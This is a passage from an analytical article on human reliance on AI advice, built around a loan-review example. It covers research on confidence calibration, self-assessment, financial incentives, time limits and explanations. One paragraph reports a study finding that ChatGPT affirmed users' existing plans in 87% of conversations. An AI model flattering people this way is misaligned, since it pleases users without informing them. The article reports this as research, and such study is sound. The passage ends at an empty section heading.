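The shorter reading times suggest that people put in less effort when they expect the system to be right. But effort may not explain the whole difference, because recruiters with the worse system also got better at working with it over time. The result also does not mean that employers should generally buy worse systems, since reviewers do little harm by accepting everything from a system much more accurate than they are.

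### Confidence shown for each case

The reviewer cannot tell from a system's overall accuracy which files to check. Many systems can also report a confidence score, an estimate of how likely each recommendation is to be right. These scores are well calibrated if, for example, the system is right on 80% of the files it marks as 80% certain. They have high metacognitive sensitivity if they are higher for right recommendations than for wrong ones.

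A system can have one of these qualities without the other. If it is right on 80 files out of 100 and reports 80% on every file, it is perfectly calibrated, but its scores give the reviewer no help in choosing what to check. Another system with the same overall accuracy might behave like this:

| Reported confidence | Files | Recommendation right |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 70 | 68 |
| 90% | 30 | 12 |

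These scores are badly calibrated, since the system is right on only 40% of the files it marks as 90% certain. They are still far more useful to someone who has learned what they mean. A reviewer who is right 85% of the time on both groups would get between 93 and 94 files right on average if she accepted the system's recommendations on the first group and judged the second herself. If she took the 90% literally, she would accept those recommendations too and get only 80 right.

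Experiments suggest that people often take an AI system's confidence scores literally. Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025) write in *Metacognitive sensitivity* that people tend to trust a system more when it reports high confidence, even if its answers are inaccurate. They argue that developers should measure how well a system's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) supports this with a behavioural experiment in which people made better decisions when the AI's confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones more clearly.

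Rechkemmer and Yin got a weaker result. Their participants saw a confidence score beside every prediction, and some groups saw generally higher scores than others. Higher scores made participants think the predictions were more likely to be right, but had no reliable effect on how often participants followed them. This comparison tests how people respond to a model that is more confident in general, but not whether they can use the scores to pick out doubtful cases, as a loan reviewer needs to do. Rechkemmer and Yin cite earlier research in which people did trust a model more on its more confident predictions, and another study in which this ability varied with people's skills in mathematics and logic.

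Scores that are too high are a particular risk because a reviewer can't detect them from a single file. She would have to record the scores and compare them with what later happened, which she could never do for refused applicants. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues point out in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* that few researchers have compared how people respond to well-calibrated and badly calibrated scores.

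### People who misjudge themselves

A reviewer can fully understand an AI system's accuracy and still rely on the system too little if she overrates her own judgement. Gaole He, Stefan Buijsman and Ujwal Gadiraju (2023) came to suspect this while studying whether people understand accuracy figures. In their first study, 281 people predicted the outcome of loan applications with help from an AI system. Some received no information about its accuracy, some received a percentage, and some received a percentage with an analogy explaining it. In a second study, 248 people saw analogies drawn from several different subjects.

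The analogies did not lead people to rely on the system more appropriately in either study. The researchers suggest that participants relied on it too little because they overestimated their own ability to predict loan outcomes. If so, explaining the system's accuracy more clearly would not correct that overestimate.

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju tested this more directly in *Knowing About Knowing*, in which 249 people solved logic problems. Those who overestimated their own performance tended to underrely on the AI. A tutorial that exposed the AI's mistakes helped people judge their own ability more accurately. It also improved reliance among those who had overestimated themselves, but may have worsened it among those who had underestimated themselves. Explanations of the AI's logic did not improve self-assessment or reliance.

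Under the acceptance rule, overestimating or underestimating one's own accuracy can lead to more mistakes. If a system is right on 80 files in 100, a reviewer who is right on 68 but thinks she is right on 85 will set its advice aside when the stakes are high and work through every file herself. She will make 12 more mistakes per 100 files than if she had accepted every recommendation, and the work will take her longer. A second reviewer, who is right on 85 files but thinks she is right on 70, will accept every recommendation and make five more mistakes than if she had relied on herself. Training that lowers both reviewers' confidence would help the first but not the second, who already underestimates her accuracy.

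Accurate information about one's own ability may not be enough either. In two experiments described in the University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice*, 89 people received advice from seven artificial advisers. Some advisers were better than the participant and some were worse, and they differed in how confident they were and how reliable that confidence was. Participants did better with advice than without it, but they could have improved more. They consistently gave their own judgement too much weight, even when the researchers told them how good they and the adviser were. They fell furthest short of the best possible result with the best advisers.

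The University of Milano-Bicocca researchers suggest that people find it hard to apply a general fact to a particular case. Someone may accept that the adviser usually knows more but still too often think the current case is an exception. The loan reviewer in the earlier example of 100 files would be especially vulnerable to this mistake. She disagreed with the system on 36 files, and it was right on 24 of them. If she treats a disputed file as an exception without a specific reason, she has only a one-in-three chance of being right.

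People can get better at knowing when to defer. *Knowing (not) to know* reports two paid experiments in which human experts made predictions and could delegate any of them to an AI system. Explanations of how the AI made its predictions brought the experts' confidence closer to their performance, and as a result they delegated more often. By contrast, explanations didn't improve self-assessment on the logic problems, possibly because they help only when people can compare the system's method with what they know about the task.

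Another approach is to correct people's confidence before they start work. *Beyond Awareness* (2025) describes two studies of this kind, one with AI assistance, and concludes that designers of such systems should consider people's self-confidence. A lender could do this most simply by having reviewers judge old loans with known outcomes and then showing them their scores.

### When a recommendation changes the reviewer's confidence

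A recommendation can also change the reviewer's confidence in her own judgement. Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld of Ivey Business School studied this in an experiment with 440 people, published in *Decision Support Systems* in August 2026. As Salvador (2026) describes it in *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*, each participant had a short conversation with another player and decided how much money to give them. The participant then predicted how much the other player had given in return and rated their confidence in that prediction. The researchers then showed them an estimate presented as an AI's, which they had deliberately set above or below the participant's own. Finally, participants could revise their prediction, and they rated their confidence again.

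People were less confident after receiving the advice, and those who rejected it lost more confidence than those who accepted it. A person could therefore keep their original answer but feel less sure of it.

The researchers also looked at how well each person's confidence matched their accuracy. Among people whose confidence matched it well, 48% of those with low confidence moved towards the advice, compared with 14% of those with high confidence. The difference was smaller among people whose confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In an earlier conference paper, Soleimanof and Neufeld (2025) attributed the rejection of AI advice mainly to people's initial overconfidence, and less to distrust of AI.

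Every participant in the experiment received advice, so some of the fall in confidence may have come from answering twice. The researchers also set each advised estimate by reference to the participant's own guess. It therefore contained no information about the other player, and although the experiment can show who gives way to advice, it can't show whether they were wise to do so.

When advice does contain information, losing confidence after a disagreement is often the correct response. The loan reviewer's first answers were right on 68 of the 100 files. The recommendations divide those files into two groups:

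| | Files | Her first answer right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| System agrees with her | 64 | 56 | 88% |
| System disagrees with her | 36 | 12 | 33% |

If a reviewer starts out 68% confident in every answer, the system's agreement should raise her confidence to 88% and its disagreement should lower it to 33%. With only two possible answers, she should switch when it disagrees. If she keeps her answer but becomes less confident in it, she has learned from the recommendation but failed to act on it. The loss of confidence would do harm if the system were poor, or if she became less sure of herself on later files where she had good grounds for her view.

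Other experiments have found that AI advice makes people more confident. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, chose difficult questions that the AI answered wrongly. People with access to the AI were correct about a third as often as people without it, yet their confidence was nearly twice as high. In *The Effect of AI Advice on Human Confidence in Decision-Making*, 458 people classified images with or without AI advice. The advice could increase their overconfidence, but showing them how certain the AI was reduced this effect.

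The difference probably depends on whether people already have an answer. Soleimanof and Neufeld's participants had committed to a prediction before they learned that the AI disagreed. Marcoccia and colleagues' participants faced questions that many of them could not have answered alone, so the AI often supplied an answer they didn't have. Loan reviewers who see the recommendation along with the file may never form their own view, in which case they are more likely to become too confident than to lose confidence.

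### Liking AI and being influenced by it

Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes, psychologists at City St George's, University of London, tested whether disliking AI protects people from its mistakes. They ran three investment experiments with more than 1,250 people, published in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*. Antipov (2026) reports in *Ненавидите нейросети?* ("Do you hate neural networks?") that participants first said whether they would rather have financial advice from a person or an AI, and most chose a person. They then looked at investment options and made a provisional decision. After receiving advice from a human or an AI, assigned at random, they could change the amount they invested. Their choices determined how much real money they won or lost.

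In all three experiments, AI advice changed people's investments about as much as human advice did. In one experiment that also measured trust, people who trusted AI less were keener to have a human adviser, but AI advice did not influence them any less. Musso and Kappes suggest that people may dislike AI for reasons largely unrelated to whether a particular piece of advice seems useful.

Two earlier experiments by the same researchers involved many repeated decisions, with 138 people making investments over 32 rounds and 578 people over 26 (Musso and Kappes, 2023). Musso's *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* presented the problem as underreliance, in which people manage money badly and advice can help, but algorithm aversion might stop them from using it. The 2026 results suggest that algorithm aversion is a weaker barrier than people's stated preferences imply, at least once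 they have seen the advice. But the researchers did not examine how good the advice was, so equal influence could mean equally good or equally poor reliance.

*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) reports an even larger gap between preference and behaviour. In three experiments, 1,176 people received investment recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional. They followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often and were more satisfied with them. Yet when participants in one experiment could choose their adviser, most chose the professional. ChatGPT's advantage shrank when people could watch how their investments were doing. Investment results are an unreliable sign of whether advice was good, and seeing them distracted people from the quality of the recommendation. A loan reviewer who judges a system by a few recent defaults could make the same mistake.

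In those experiments, participants had no sure way to tell whether the advice was good. Researchers at the University of Bayreuth used a choice that people could check. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, offered participants two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect that mattered. The University of Bayreuth (2026) gives these results:

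| Advice | Share choosing the better fund |
|---|---|
| None | about 64% |
| AI chatbot recommends the better fund | about 87% |
| AI chatbot recommends the worse fund | about 34% |

Telling people that the chatbot belonged to a bank that could profit from their choice did not measurably weaken the chatbot's influence. Human advisers whom the researchers paid to promote a fund also swayed people, but significantly less than the chatbot did.

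These figures can be used to estimate how accurate such a chatbot must be to improve people's choices. If it recommends the better fund with probability $q$, and people respond to it in the same way regardless of its record, the share who choose well is $0.87q + 0.34(1-q)$. This exceeds the 64% who choose well without the chatbot once $q$ is above about 57%. The chatbot can therefore help the group even if it is somewhat less accurate than people are by themselves, because some of them resist its bad advice. However, always recommending the worse fund lowers the share who choose well by 30 percentage points, while always recommending the better one raises it by only 23.

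People can also rate advice highly without acting on it. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 572 people, some of whom served as advisers. The others decided how to divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, after discussing the decision with ChatGPT, with a human adviser, or with nobody. People rated ChatGPT as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. Yet average donations were £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person, and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could be due to chance.

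One reason may be that both kinds of adviser gave similar recommendations. When they named an amount to donate, it averaged £36.70 for ChatGPT and £35.90 for the human advisers. ChatGPT also affirmed what people already planned to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. Such affirmation could make an adviser pleasant without changing anyone's mind. Decisions about donating also have no correct answer, so Maier and colleagues' results are better evidence about persuasion than about overreliance.

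Some evidence suggests that the source of advice matters to people who have to act on it. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of many others) that reports a strong advantage for human advice when people must decide whether to follow it, as opposed to merely evaluating it. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), a field experiment on investment decisions at a savings bank, found that involving a human adviser made AI-based advice more attractive to customers, largely through its emotional appeal. Adding a human adviser may therefore make customers more willing to accept the advice without improving it.

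Attitudes to AI may also affect how well people judge its advice, even where they don't affect how much they follow it. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, 295 people tried to tell real faces from computer-generated ones, with guidance that was right only half the time, no better than chance. Among those who believed the guidance came from an AI, people with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling the faces apart. Attitudes to AI made no such difference when people believed the guidance came from humans. The best policy was to ignore the guidance, and people who liked AI apparently found that harder to do.

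## Pay, penalties and the size of the stakes

The acceptance rule predicts that larger rewards and penalties will make people check more, as long as checking helps. Researchers have tested this mostly with payments of a few cents per answer. The payments usually changed how people treated the advice, but the biggest improvement came on puzzles people could solve themselves.

### Ten cents against wrong advice

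In five experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues asked 3,132 people six questions each about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so the language model that supplied the advice was almost always wrong, but participants did not know this.

In the first two experiments, participants' answers had no consequences for them. People without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions in one experiment and 44% in the other, while people who could ask the AI for advice declined 6% and 3%.

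In the other three experiments, half of the participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and received nothing for declining. In the first, with 812 people, the payments were explained once at the start, and people rated their confidence after each answer. The second, with 843 people, dropped the confidence ratings and included a reminder of the payments at every question. In the third, with 853 people, the advice appeared automatically.

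| Experiment | AI advice | Declined, no money | Declined, money | Right, no money | Right, money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | 17% | 21% | 28% | 33% |
| First | On request | 1% | 2% | 10% | 17% |
| Second | None | 32% | 41% | 28% | 27% |
| Second | On request | 2% | 8% | 11% | 16% |
| Third | None | 35% | 39% | 27% | 27% |
| Third | Automatic | 1% | 7% | 7% | 14% |

Money led people to ask for less advice. The average number of requests fell from 5.44 to 4.93 out of six in the first experiment and from 5.27 to 4.53 in the second. In all three experiments, people with AI advice got more answers right when money was at stake. According to one summary sentence in the paper, money improved accuracy when advice was unavailable, but the figures for that experiment show the opposite.

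Asking for advice less often explains only part of the improvement. If people in the second experiment were right on 27% of the questions they answered without advice, fewer requests would account for about two of the five percentage points. In the third experiment everyone saw the advice, yet the share of right answers doubled, so people must have rejected more of it. They may also have looked up some answers elsewhere, which the researchers did not record. But if they had, money should also have helped people without the AI, and in the last two experiments it did not.

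Even with this improvement, people with the AI did much worse than people without it. In the second experiment, those with both the AI and money at stake got 16% of the questions right, declined 8% and got 76% wrong. That works out at an average loss of 6 cents per question, when they could have lost nothing by declining every question. People without the AI lost an average of half a cent per question.

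Their confidence helps explain why they kept answering. When a right answer gains 10 cents and a wrong one loses 10 cents, answering pays only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. In the first experiment, people with the AI and money at stake rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average. If they had a 73.5% chance of being right, they would have earned an average of 4.7 cents per answer. Answering therefore looked like a good bet to them, and a payment of $10 would have made it look even better.

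Without the AI, people with money at stake rated their confidence at only 37.7. Someone who thinks the AI is right three-quarters of the time, and that she alone would be right about a third of the time, should accept its advice however much is at stake. Money can help her only if it makes her question those beliefs. It had no noticeable effect of that kind here, since people with the AI rated their confidence at 75.9 without money at stake and 73.5 with it.

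Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that money would make people decline questions more often, but that access to the AI would weaken this effect. They found no sign of this weakening in any of the three experiments. In the second, money raised the share of declined questions by nine percentage points without the AI and by six with it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Even so, people with the AI rarely declined. For a loan reviewer, the equivalent of declining would be to send a doubtful file to a senior colleague or ask the applicant for another document.

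Because almost all the advice was wrong, these experiments cannot show whether money makes people better at telling good advice from bad. Participants who became suspicious of everything the AI suggested would also have got more answers right.

### Pay and feedback together

In three experiments reported in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), 1,372 people tried to solve seven short puzzles, each with an obvious answer that is wrong and a right answer that takes some thought. Most participants could consult a chatbot. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the obvious wrong one, with a short justification in both cases.

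In the first experiment, which offered no bonus for accuracy, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71.0% when it had the right answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles and accepted 79.8% of the wrong answers it gave them.

The third experiment tested whether people would do better if they were rewarded for right answers. For every right answer, 238 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery. They also learned immediately after each puzzle whether they were right. Another 212 participants received neither bonuses nor feedback. One puzzle came without the chatbot, for comparison.

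| | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected wrong advice after consulting the chatbot | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Followed right advice after consulting the chatbot | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Solved the puzzle when the chatbot had the wrong answer | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Solved the puzzle when the chatbot had the right answer | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Solved the puzzle without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

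People given pay and feedback rejected more wrong advice without rejecting more right advice, so they had not simply become more suspicious of all advice. But wrong advice still hurt their performance. They solved 45.5% of the puzzles when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% on the puzzle they faced alone.

It is impossible to say how much of the improvement came from the money, because everyone who received the bonuses also received feedback. Pay raises the stakes, which makes thinking more worthwhile, while immediate feedback gives someone who copied a wrong answer from the chatbot a reason to trust it less. After several puzzles, she may realise that the chatbot is wrong about half the time. She may also notice that the obvious answers tend to be wrong, which would help her even without the chatbot.

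The difference could have come from pay alone, from feedback alone, or only from the two combined. Shaw and Nave would have needed two more groups to separate these explanations, one with pay alone and one with feedback alone. Marcoccia and colleagues varied money without adding feedback, and their participants improved, but by less and on very different questions.

A lender would need to know whether the bonuses or the immediate feedback mattered. It could start paying bonuses next month, but it could not tell a reviewer within seconds whether her decision was right, because defaults take months to appear.

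Feedback did not remove the extra confidence people got from the chatbot either. In the third experiment, participants' average confidence was 82.2 out of 100 with the chatbot available and 77.5 without it. They were about equally confident whether its answer was right or wrong, and pay and feedback made no reliable difference. Still, each extra ten points of confidence went with 22% higher odds of being right.

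### When more effort does not help

People can try harder without making better decisions. In *Raising the Stakes*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants gave a first answer, saw an AI system's prediction, and then gave a final answer. The paper's second version (2025) describes an experiment in which 302 people worked under ordinary conditions, under the threat of losing pay for mistakes, or under a time limit.

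The threat of losing pay made people more careful. They spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice. But this had little effect on how well they used the advice or how many reviews they judged correctly.

The likely reason is that the task gave participants little to check. Many looked for typing errors or considered how specific a review was, and several admitted to guessing. In the experiment in the paper's first version, participants were right only 48% to 49% of the time, no better than chance. Similarly, if a loan file contained nothing that separated good applicants from bad ones, a larger bonus might make the reviewer work longer, but it would not improve her decisions.

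The first version had a more optimistic conclusion. People who stood to lose 80 cents for each mistake changed their minds in response to good advice more often than people on fixed pay, but people with only 10 cents at stake gave in to bad advice more often than those on fixed pay. The analysis covered 85 people, and overall accuracy was almost the same whether or not pay depended on performance. After the larger experiment, Haduong and Smith wrote that performance pressure might be useful but that they had found no consistent benefits.

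The first version also limited how much participants could lose. The 80-cent penalties came out of a possible bonus of $2, so a participant who had made three mistakes had nothing left to lose. At an accuracy of about 50%, most people could expect to make more than three mistakes on the eight high-stakes reviews. They received no feedback, so they could not know when the bonus had run out. But an employee who knows that she has already lost her annual bonus has no financial reason to check the next file.

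People's trust in the AI was a better predictor of how they used its advice than their attitude to risk was. Ten participants in the later experiment said they began to rely on the AI after its first few predictions matched their own answers. Because these participants were guessing, they had learned very little about the AI's accuracy from those matches.

### Less time to decide

A time limit makes checking harder to justify, because time spent checking is not available for the rest of the decision. The acceptance rule therefore predicts that people in a hurry will accept more advice.

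Haduong and Smith's results fit this prediction. Participants took about 30 seconds per review when there was no time limit, but only about 20 when the limit was 30. Under the limit, they relied heavily on the AI, used its advice less well and made more mistakes. One participant described going along with the AI in the timed rounds but looking for typing errors and missing punctuation in the others. Since people had time to spare, the researchers suspect that anxiety about the clock contributed to the worse performance.

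Shaw and Nave found a different pattern in their second experiment, in which 228 of 485 participants had 30 seconds per puzzle. The limit reduced the share of puzzles that people solved without the chatbot from 46.9% to 32.6%, but it did not lead them to consult the chatbot more often. People with the limit followed the chatbot's wrong answers about as often as those with no limit (72.3% of the time compared with 74.6%) and followed its right answers less often (67.4% compared with 80.3%). The limit's larger effect on following right answers than wrong ones could be due to chance.

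The time limit hurt the answers people gave after rejecting the chatbot's advice more. Shaw and Nave pooled all three experiments and looked at the puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. Under the time limit, people rejected its answer and found the right one on 6.2% of these puzzles, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong on 13.8%. With pay and feedback, the figures were 37.1% and about 5%. So when people rejected wrong advice, they found the right answer less than a third of the time under the limit, and almost nine times in ten with pay and feedback.

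A loan reviewer who overrides a wrong recommendation is automatically right, unlike someone solving a puzzle, who can reject one wrong answer and choose another. Haste could still harm her decisions in a similar way, because she might override on a vague suspicion instead of a discrepancy she had found, and so reject more of the right recommendations along with the wrong ones.

The chatbot was also more useful to people in a hurry. Among participants who consulted it at least twice, those under the time limit solved 71.3% of the puzzles when it had the right answer and 12.1% when it had the wrong one. If it is right with probability $q$, they can expect to do better than the 32.6% that people managed alone when

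$$0.713\,q + 0.121\,(1-q) > 0.326,$$

which means when $q$ is above about 35%. The same calculation without a time limit gives about 44%. This comparison is only rough, because people who chose to use the chatbot often may have differed from the rest in ability. Still, it suggests that refusing all help under time pressure can be a costly mistake, even when the help is quite unreliable.

### Paying people to decide for themselves

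A larger reward for every right answer makes both good advice and checking it more valuable. Holstein and colleagues therefore tested bonuses that people could earn only by deciding for themselves. Their 180 participants had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images into 16 categories. They saw the AI's answer and a rough indication of its confidence, and could accept the answer or press a button to classify the image themselves.

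Sixty people received ordinary pay of 6 pence for each right answer, however they reached it. Another 60 received 3 pence for each right answer and a flat bonus of 3 pence if they had chosen to solve the image. The remaining 60 received 3 pence for each right answer and a targeted bonus of 6 pence for solving an image correctly, only when the AI's confidence was low. The most that anyone could earn this way was £1.80.

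Both bonuses reduced how often people accepted the AI's answer without trying to solve the image themselves, from 50.5% of images to 13.0% with the flat bonus and 19.9% with the targeted one. Accuracy changed much less, from 64.3% with ordinary pay to 63.2% with the flat bonus and 65.3% with the targeted one.

The flat bonus encouraged people to solve images that they should have left to the AI. If the AI has an 80% chance of being right about an image and the participant has a 50% chance, then with ordinary pay, accepting the AI's answer earns 4.8 pence on average and solving the image earns 3 pence. With the flat bonus, accepting earns only 2.4 pence and solving still earns 3, so participants earn more by choosing the option that is less likely to be right.

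Participants could earn even more, 4.8 pence, by pressing the button to solve the image and then entering the AI's answer. People with the flat bonus pressed the button and then gave the same answer as the AI on 45% of images, compared with 17% for people on ordinary pay. Some must have reached the same answer honestly, but others told the researchers that they copied the AI's answer for the money. A lender that paid extra for each "independent review" would risk the same thing, because a reviewer can open the bank statements and tick the box without reading them.

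Copying pays less when the bonus applies only to images on which the AI is weak. If the AI has a 40% chance of being right and the participant has a 50% chance, copying is worth an average of 3.6 pence under this bonus and solving the image independently is worth 4.5. Even so, after choosing to solve an image, participants with this bonus gave the AI's answer 32% of the time.

Holstein and colleagues chose the images so that people and the AI would do about equally well on a third of them, the AI would do better on another third, and people would do better on the rest.

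| | Ordinary pay | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI's answer accepted** | | | |
| About equal | 48.5% | 17.7% | 32.4% |
| AI better | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| People better | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| **Final answer right** | | | |
| About equal | 61.3% | 60.1% | 59.9% |
| AI better | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| People better | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

The targeted bonus raised accuracy by about seven percentage points on the images where people should do better than the AI. It also made people less willing to accept the AI's answer on images where the AI was better, which Holstein and colleagues describe as underreliance. Yet accuracy on those images also rose. This is possible because people who pressed the button to solve an image, instead of accepting the AI's answer with one click, could still agree with the AI or copy its answer.

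The effects on accuracy are much less certain than the effects on acceptance. The paper reports even one-point differences in overall accuracy as highly significant, but its analysis gives some participants more weight than others. In an ordinary comparison of two groups of 60 people, differences that small could easily arise by chance, and the seven-point gain would also fall short of the usual standard for significance. The fall in acceptance is large enough to be convincing in either analysis.

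The targeted bonus also slowed people down, partly because they found the work more mentally demanding. They completed 23.6 images on average, compared with 25.4 for people on ordinary pay and 26.9 for people with the flat bonus. Multiplying these averages by the accuracy figures gives roughly 15.4 right answers with the targeted bonus, 16.3 with ordinary pay and 17.0 with the flat bonus. An employer who wants the most right decisions per hour could therefore prefer the flat bonus, even though it had the lowest accuracy. In lending, where wrong decisions do damage, the targeted bonus's lower error rate might matter more than processing extra applications.

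Experimenters could also pay people extra for right answers when the AI is wrong, so that copying it earns no bonus. Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, considered this for an experiment on planning trips with AI advice. They decided against it because the experiment was meant to measure how people rely on AI, and the bonus would have rewarded a particular way of relying on it.

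A bonus for correctly overriding the system can encourage bad overrides. Suppose a loan reviewer thinks a recommendation has a 60% chance of being right. She earns $1 for a right decision, and another $1 if that decision correctly overrides the system. Accepting earns her 60 cents on average, while overriding earns her 0.4 × $2 = 80 cents, so she makes more by overriding a recommendation she believes is probably right.

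### From cents to loans

Most research on AI advice treats payment as a practical detail. Kaur and colleagues reviewed 97 experiments in which people recruited online made decisions with AI. Researchers offered a bonus in 52 of them, usually for accuracy, and mostly set the amount by rule of thumb. Only 12 of the papers discussed what effect the payments might have had, and eight did not mention payment. The few experiments that varied the payments had mixed results. One found that rewards affected overreliance, while another found that the amount at stake made no difference to people's trust in a model, though it tested only a narrow range.

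Kaur and colleagues leave open whether such bonuses and penalties create real stakes. Researchers often use them to make an experiment more like real work, but rarely check whether participants behave as they would at work.

A trial at Clemson University, *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives* (Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky, 2026), should give a cleaner test of penalties. The registered plan is for 400 people to count objects in images, with and without recommendations that are right two-thirds of the time. Everyone earns 25 cents for a right answer, but a wrong one costs 12.5, 25 or 37.5 cents, depending on the group. Accepting every recommendation would therefore earn an average of 12.5, 8.3 or 4.2 cents per image. The researchers planned to finish in early October 2026, but the registry entry contains no results.

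The trial will record separately whether people look at a recommendation and whether they use it. Participants will also estimate the AI's accuracy and how many images they counted correctly, so the trial can test whether larger penalties change behaviour among people with similar beliefs. Despite its title, the trial can't show the effect of time pressure, because all groups will have the same time limit.

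Payments of a few cents can be relevant to a loan that could cost a lender $9,000, because a reviewer's checking depends on what she herself stands to gain or lose relative to her effort. A 20-cent bonus for a one-minute puzzle is comparable to a $2 bonus for a ten-minute loan file. Many reviewers get less than that for a right decision.

Bonuses for accuracy could also be large relative to basic pay. In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, six right answers earned 60 cents, more than the basic payment of 30 pence. Few employers offer accuracy bonuses larger than the salary. But participants had no job or reputation to lose and would never meet anyone harmed by their mistakes.

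These experiments are better evidence that money can change behaviour than of how much money it would take. Marcoccia and colleagues compared 10 cents with nothing, and Shaw and Nave compared 20 cents, a lottery and feedback with nothing. Neither comparison shows whether $2 would do more than 20 cents. Part of the effect may come from reminding people that accuracy matters. Money clearly led people to decline more questions only after Marcoccia and colleagues began mentioning it at every question. But they had also stopped asking about confidence, so the reminders may not be the reason.

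Higher stakes at work also bring more responsibility, and the evidence on its effects is mixed. Marcoccia and colleagues cite research by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) in which holding people accountable for accuracy reduced their overreliance on automated aids. Haduong and Smith cite a survey of business managers by Gazit, Arazy and Hertz (2023) in which the pressure of responsibility led to less appropriate reliance on AI.

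One reason for the difference could be that a reviewer may get extra blame for a wrong override. In the experiments with penalties, people lost the same amount for a mistake whether or not the AI had recommended it. Suppose instead that a reviewer loses three times as much for a wrong override as for accepting a wrong recommendation, and earns nothing extra for being right. She should then override only if she is at least 75% sure that the recommendation is wrong. Doubling both penalties would give her more reason to read the bank statements, but she would still need to be 75% sure before overriding.

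## Explanations that make an error easier to find

A lender can pay its reviewers more to read the bank statements, or it can reduce how much they need to read. If the system shows why it recommends approval, the reviewer might spot a bad reason and override the recommendation without working through the whole file. Much of the research on explainable AI, which develops ways to show people why a system gave a particular answer, is motivated by this hope. Under the acceptance rule, that hope is realistic only if checking the explanation takes less effort than judging the case without the system's help.

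### Checking an answer without finding it

Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the recommendation. They compare two explanations that both highlight part of a text. In one, an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted article that gives his birthplace, so a reader can confirm the answer in seconds. In the other, an AI judges a film review to be positive and highlights the opening, where the reviewer praises the special effects. The reviewer goes on to call the film terrible, so a reader who stops at the highlight will accept a wrong answer.

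The highlight in the film review may be a faithful explanation, meaning that those words did produce the AI's answer. Fok and Weld think faithfulness matters less than verifiability for a single decision. A line showing the stated income beside the salary deposits would help the loan reviewer even if the system had never compared the two.

An explanation that people can check perfectly is valuable even when the AI is poor. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations always show whether it is right. Someone who is 80% accurate alone would accept the right answers and solve the rest, which gives

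$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 82\%.$$

A loan reviewer has only two answers to choose from, so if she could verify every recommendation, she would make no mistakes, however bad the system was.

To support their argument, Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from published experiments by whether the AI's explanation let people verify its answer. They judged that it did not in 24 of them. In 21 of those, including one from an experiment on lending, people working with the AI did not outperform the better of the two working alone. In the other three, they did, but they also did so when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. In all five results where the explanation did allow verification, people working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone.

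This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks because Fok and Weld decided which explanations were verifiable after the results were known. The line between verifiable and unverifiable explanations is also unclear. Two of the experiments used multiple-choice questions about long texts, but Fok and Weld counted the explanations as verifiable only in the one where the explanations were interactive. Experiments that deliberately vary how easy an explanation is to check are a better test.

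### Four explanations of one loan

In the loan file from the first section, the applicant states a monthly income of $4,600 and one car loan. The bank statements show a salary of $3,900 and payments to a second lender. Suppose the system recommends approval and can show any of four explanations.

The system could show how much each detail counted, which researchers call a feature-based explanation. The stated income might count strongly for approval and the car loan slightly against it. One common method, SHAP, estimates these weights by changing the applicant's details and observing how the system's output changes. For text, the system can highlight the most influential words. The reviewer can check whether the system used sensible details, and she might notice an absurd one, such as what time the applicant sent the form. But the stated income would have the same weight whether or not it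 was true.

An example-based explanation would show her similar past cases, such as three borrowers with incomes near $4,600 and one car loan each, all of whom repaid. She can check their records and judge how closely they resemble the applicant. But three repayments are weak evidence. If one in ten such borrowers defaults, three chosen at random will all repay 73% of the time, and even if three in ten default, this will happen 34% of the time. These borrowers are also the wrong comparison, because the applicant earns $3,900.

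A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed the answer. Here, the system might report that it would have recommended refusal if the income had been below $4,200. The reviewer could check this by rerunning the system with a lower income. That would not show whether $4,200 is a sensible limit, but she would know to look up the income first. A quick look at the salary deposits would then show that the recommendation depends on a false number.

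Finally, the system could cite its sources, for example by linking the income figure to the relevant page of the bank statements. This is the quickest way for her to check a stated fact. But citations don't help her find facts the system leaves out, so she could confirm every citation and still miss the payments to the second lender.

### More agreement, right or wrong

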